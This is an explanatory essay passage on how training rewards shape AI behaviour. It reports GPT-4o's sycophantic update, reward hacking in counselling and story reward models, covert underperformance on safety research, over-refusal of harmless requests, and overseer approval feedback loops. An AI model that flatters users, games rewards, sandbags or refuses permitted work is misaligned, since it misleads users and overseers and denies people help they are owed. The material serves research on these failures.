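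The checker did much worse on a second set of questions that it had not trained on. It showed answers to 9.5% of them, and 43% of those answers were wrong. Under the penalties used, it would have scored better by showing no answers. A hospital should therefore test such a checker on its own patients before relying on it.

Errors in grading are another problem. The automatic grader accepted only answers that matched a list. Terven and colleagues reviewed 150 responses and found that 40 of the 62 the grader had marked wrong were right. They had not chosen these responses at random, so the share is weak evidence about the whole test. But a developer who trains with such a grader penalises right answers, and a larger penalty makes each grading mistake more harmful.

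There is also evidence that models fail to use information they already have. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined ten small models just before they began to answer. The models' internal states helped to distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions, but on average the models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable ones. Some components, mostly in the earlier layers, pushed towards an answer, and later ones counteracted this too weakly. Better training might therefore reduce guessing without adding new knowledge.

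### When users provide the score

Many questions have no checkable answer, so developers also train on people's opinions. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI explained in May that it had added a new score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the influence of the main score, which had kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the standard tests looked good and users in a trial seemed to like the model. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy.

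A small calculation shows how adding a score can have this effect. Suppose an honest reply gets 0.9 for quality and 60% of users approve of it, while a flattering reply gets 0.7 for quality and 85% approve. If the total score is quality plus *w* times the approval rate, the flattering reply wins when

0.7 + 0.85*w* > 0.9 + 0.6*w*, or *w* > 0.8

Raising *w* from 0.7 to 0.9 barely changes either total, but it reverses which reply training makes more likely. This can happen even if nobody wants a flattering model.

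Later research suggests that users' ratings are a poor way to detect the problem. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which sycophantic models endorsed users more often than people judging the same situations did, and users preferred and trusted those models more. They also cite a study of real conversations with Anthropic's Claude, which found that users gave favourable ratings to conversations in which their beliefs, values or actions moved further from reality.

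### Penalties that change during training

A developer can collect experts' choices between pairs of responses and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict them. The reward model then scores the main model's responses. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) did this with clinical psychologists' opinions of replies to counselling clients. They also tested a reward model for short stories, based on readers' preferences.

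In both cases the reward model's score kept rising, while the quality of the responses on a separate test first improved and then fell. By the end, about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay", compared with almost none at the start, and nearly every story contained the word "galactic". This is reward hacking, in which a model earns a higher score without doing better work. Holstein and colleagues' participants who earned a bonus by copying the AI's answer did something similar, though a model can do it without intending anything.

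Baldo and colleagues' remedy adds penalties while training is under way:

1. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses with their scores. It looks for a bad habit that the reward model seems to favour, and describes it.
2. A smaller model checks every new response for the habits on the list.
3. The training score falls by 0.5 for each habit found.
4. A penalty leaves the list once none of the checked responses triggers it.

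The table shows the separate test's scores, on a scale from 1 to 6 for counselling and from 0 to 100 for stories.

| | Counselling, best | Counselling, end | Stories, best | Stories, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With changing penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The penalties worked best on rare habits. Explaining at length why a technique works, or reassuring clients that an exercise would be no burden, disappeared within a few steps. Three common habits became less frequent but persisted until the end of training:

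- telling clients what they had realised before they had said so themselves;
- asking several questions at once;
- opening with filler such as "Nice" or "Okay, so".

When one client said that talking to an old friend was not the same any more, the model trained on the reward model alone began with "Okay" and wrote two paragraphs of interpretation. The model trained with penalties acknowledged the change and asked what the client missed most.

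Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the reward model by adding about 15,000 examples in which the better response avoided the bad habits. When they repeated the training, the score again rose while quality fell, this time mostly through different habits. The old and new reward models had predicted people's preferences about equally well (78.5% and 78.6%), so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the weakness.

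These results come from simulated clients and AI judges, not from people in treatment. The main judge was the same model that proposed the penalties, which may have biased it towards the method, but two other AI judges reached the same conclusion. The method can respond only to habits that have already appeared in the model's output.

Penalising the visible signs of misconduct can hide those signs while the misconduct continues. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without saying so, and that this tendency grew during reinforcement learning. OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

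### Refusing too much

Baldo and colleagues' reward model favoured, among other habits, putting a self-protective disclaimer before an observation, which resembles defensive medicine. Although a model has no career to protect, training can produce similar behaviour if it penalises one kind of mistake much more than another.

The clearest case is over-refusal, in which a model turns down harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) built a test for this, *XSTest*, which includes questions such as how to "kill" a Python process, meaning stop a computer program. They found that Llama 2, a model from Meta, refused many of these safe questions.

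Let *q* be the chance that a request is harmful, *C* the penalty for helping with a harmful request and *r* the penalty for refusing a harmless one. Refusing gives the better average score if

*qC* > (1 − *q*)*r*, or *q* > *r*/(*r* + *C*)

If *C* is 99 and *r* is 1, refusing is better whenever the chance of harm is above 1%. A nurse who needs to know the toxic dose of a common painkiller to treat a patient might then get no answer. If *r* is zero, refusing is never worse than answering. This is the guessing problem in reverse, because the unpenalized mistake is now an unnecessary refusal.

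Developers can correct this by penalising both mistakes. The same applies to a model that says "I don't know" too often. With a penalty μ for abstaining on a question that has an answer, answering pays if

*p* > (λ − μ)/(1 + λ)

With λ = 3, a μ of 1 lowers the threshold from 75% to 50%. Mohamadi and colleagues suggest penalising unnecessary abstention in future work. But the developer first has to find the unnecessary abstentions and refusals, which are easy to overlook because a user who is refused may just look elsewhere, whereas a wrong answer may lead to a complaint or a lawsuit. A developer that retrains a model after a lawsuit therefore has a reason to make it too cautious.

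A better estimate of when a model is likely to be right can reduce both wrong answers and needless abstentions, whereas changing a penalty only trades one for the other. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small add-on to read the components that influence whether a model answers. It chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more often than the models did on their own, and it cut needless abstentions by a factor of 2.5.

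### When careless approvals become training data

Overseers' approvals can also become training data, and Mitchell and colleagues describe how this could create a feedback loop:

1. An overseer gets tired and approves plans that merely sound convincing.
2. The developer counts these approvals as successes.
3. Training makes confident summaries and oversimplified plans more common.
4. The next overseer finds the agent's work easier to skim and harder to question.

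This is an argument rather than an experimental result, but the evidence on sycophancy makes it plausible. In both cases, training rewards whatever people approve of, and people approve of some things for bad reasons. This can happen even if developers don't intend to tire or mislead anyone.

In the earlier example of 10,000 triage patients, nurses correct 30 of the 200 cases that the program rates as less urgent than they are. The other 170 go back to the developer marked as confirmed by a nurse. If the developer retrains the program on these records, most examples of this mistake will train it to repeat the mistake. Collecting ten times as many records will not help, because the proportion stays the same. The developer may not notice the problem, since the error rate in the records is 0.3% when the true rate is 2%.

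Mitchell and colleagues do not expect the problem to shrink as developers replace human ratings with AI ratings, because human feedback then becomes even less able to correct a model that has gone wrong. They want developers to check approvals against independent measures of how well people are overseeing the system. For example, a developer could use approvals only from sessions in which the overseer caught the errors that the deployer had planted.

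The redesigned triage screen would also supply better training data, because nurses choose a level before seeing the program's. But if the nurse and the program both choose level 4 for the woman with the aching jaw, the developer won't learn of the error unless the hospital links her triage record to the diagnosis the doctor made three hours later.
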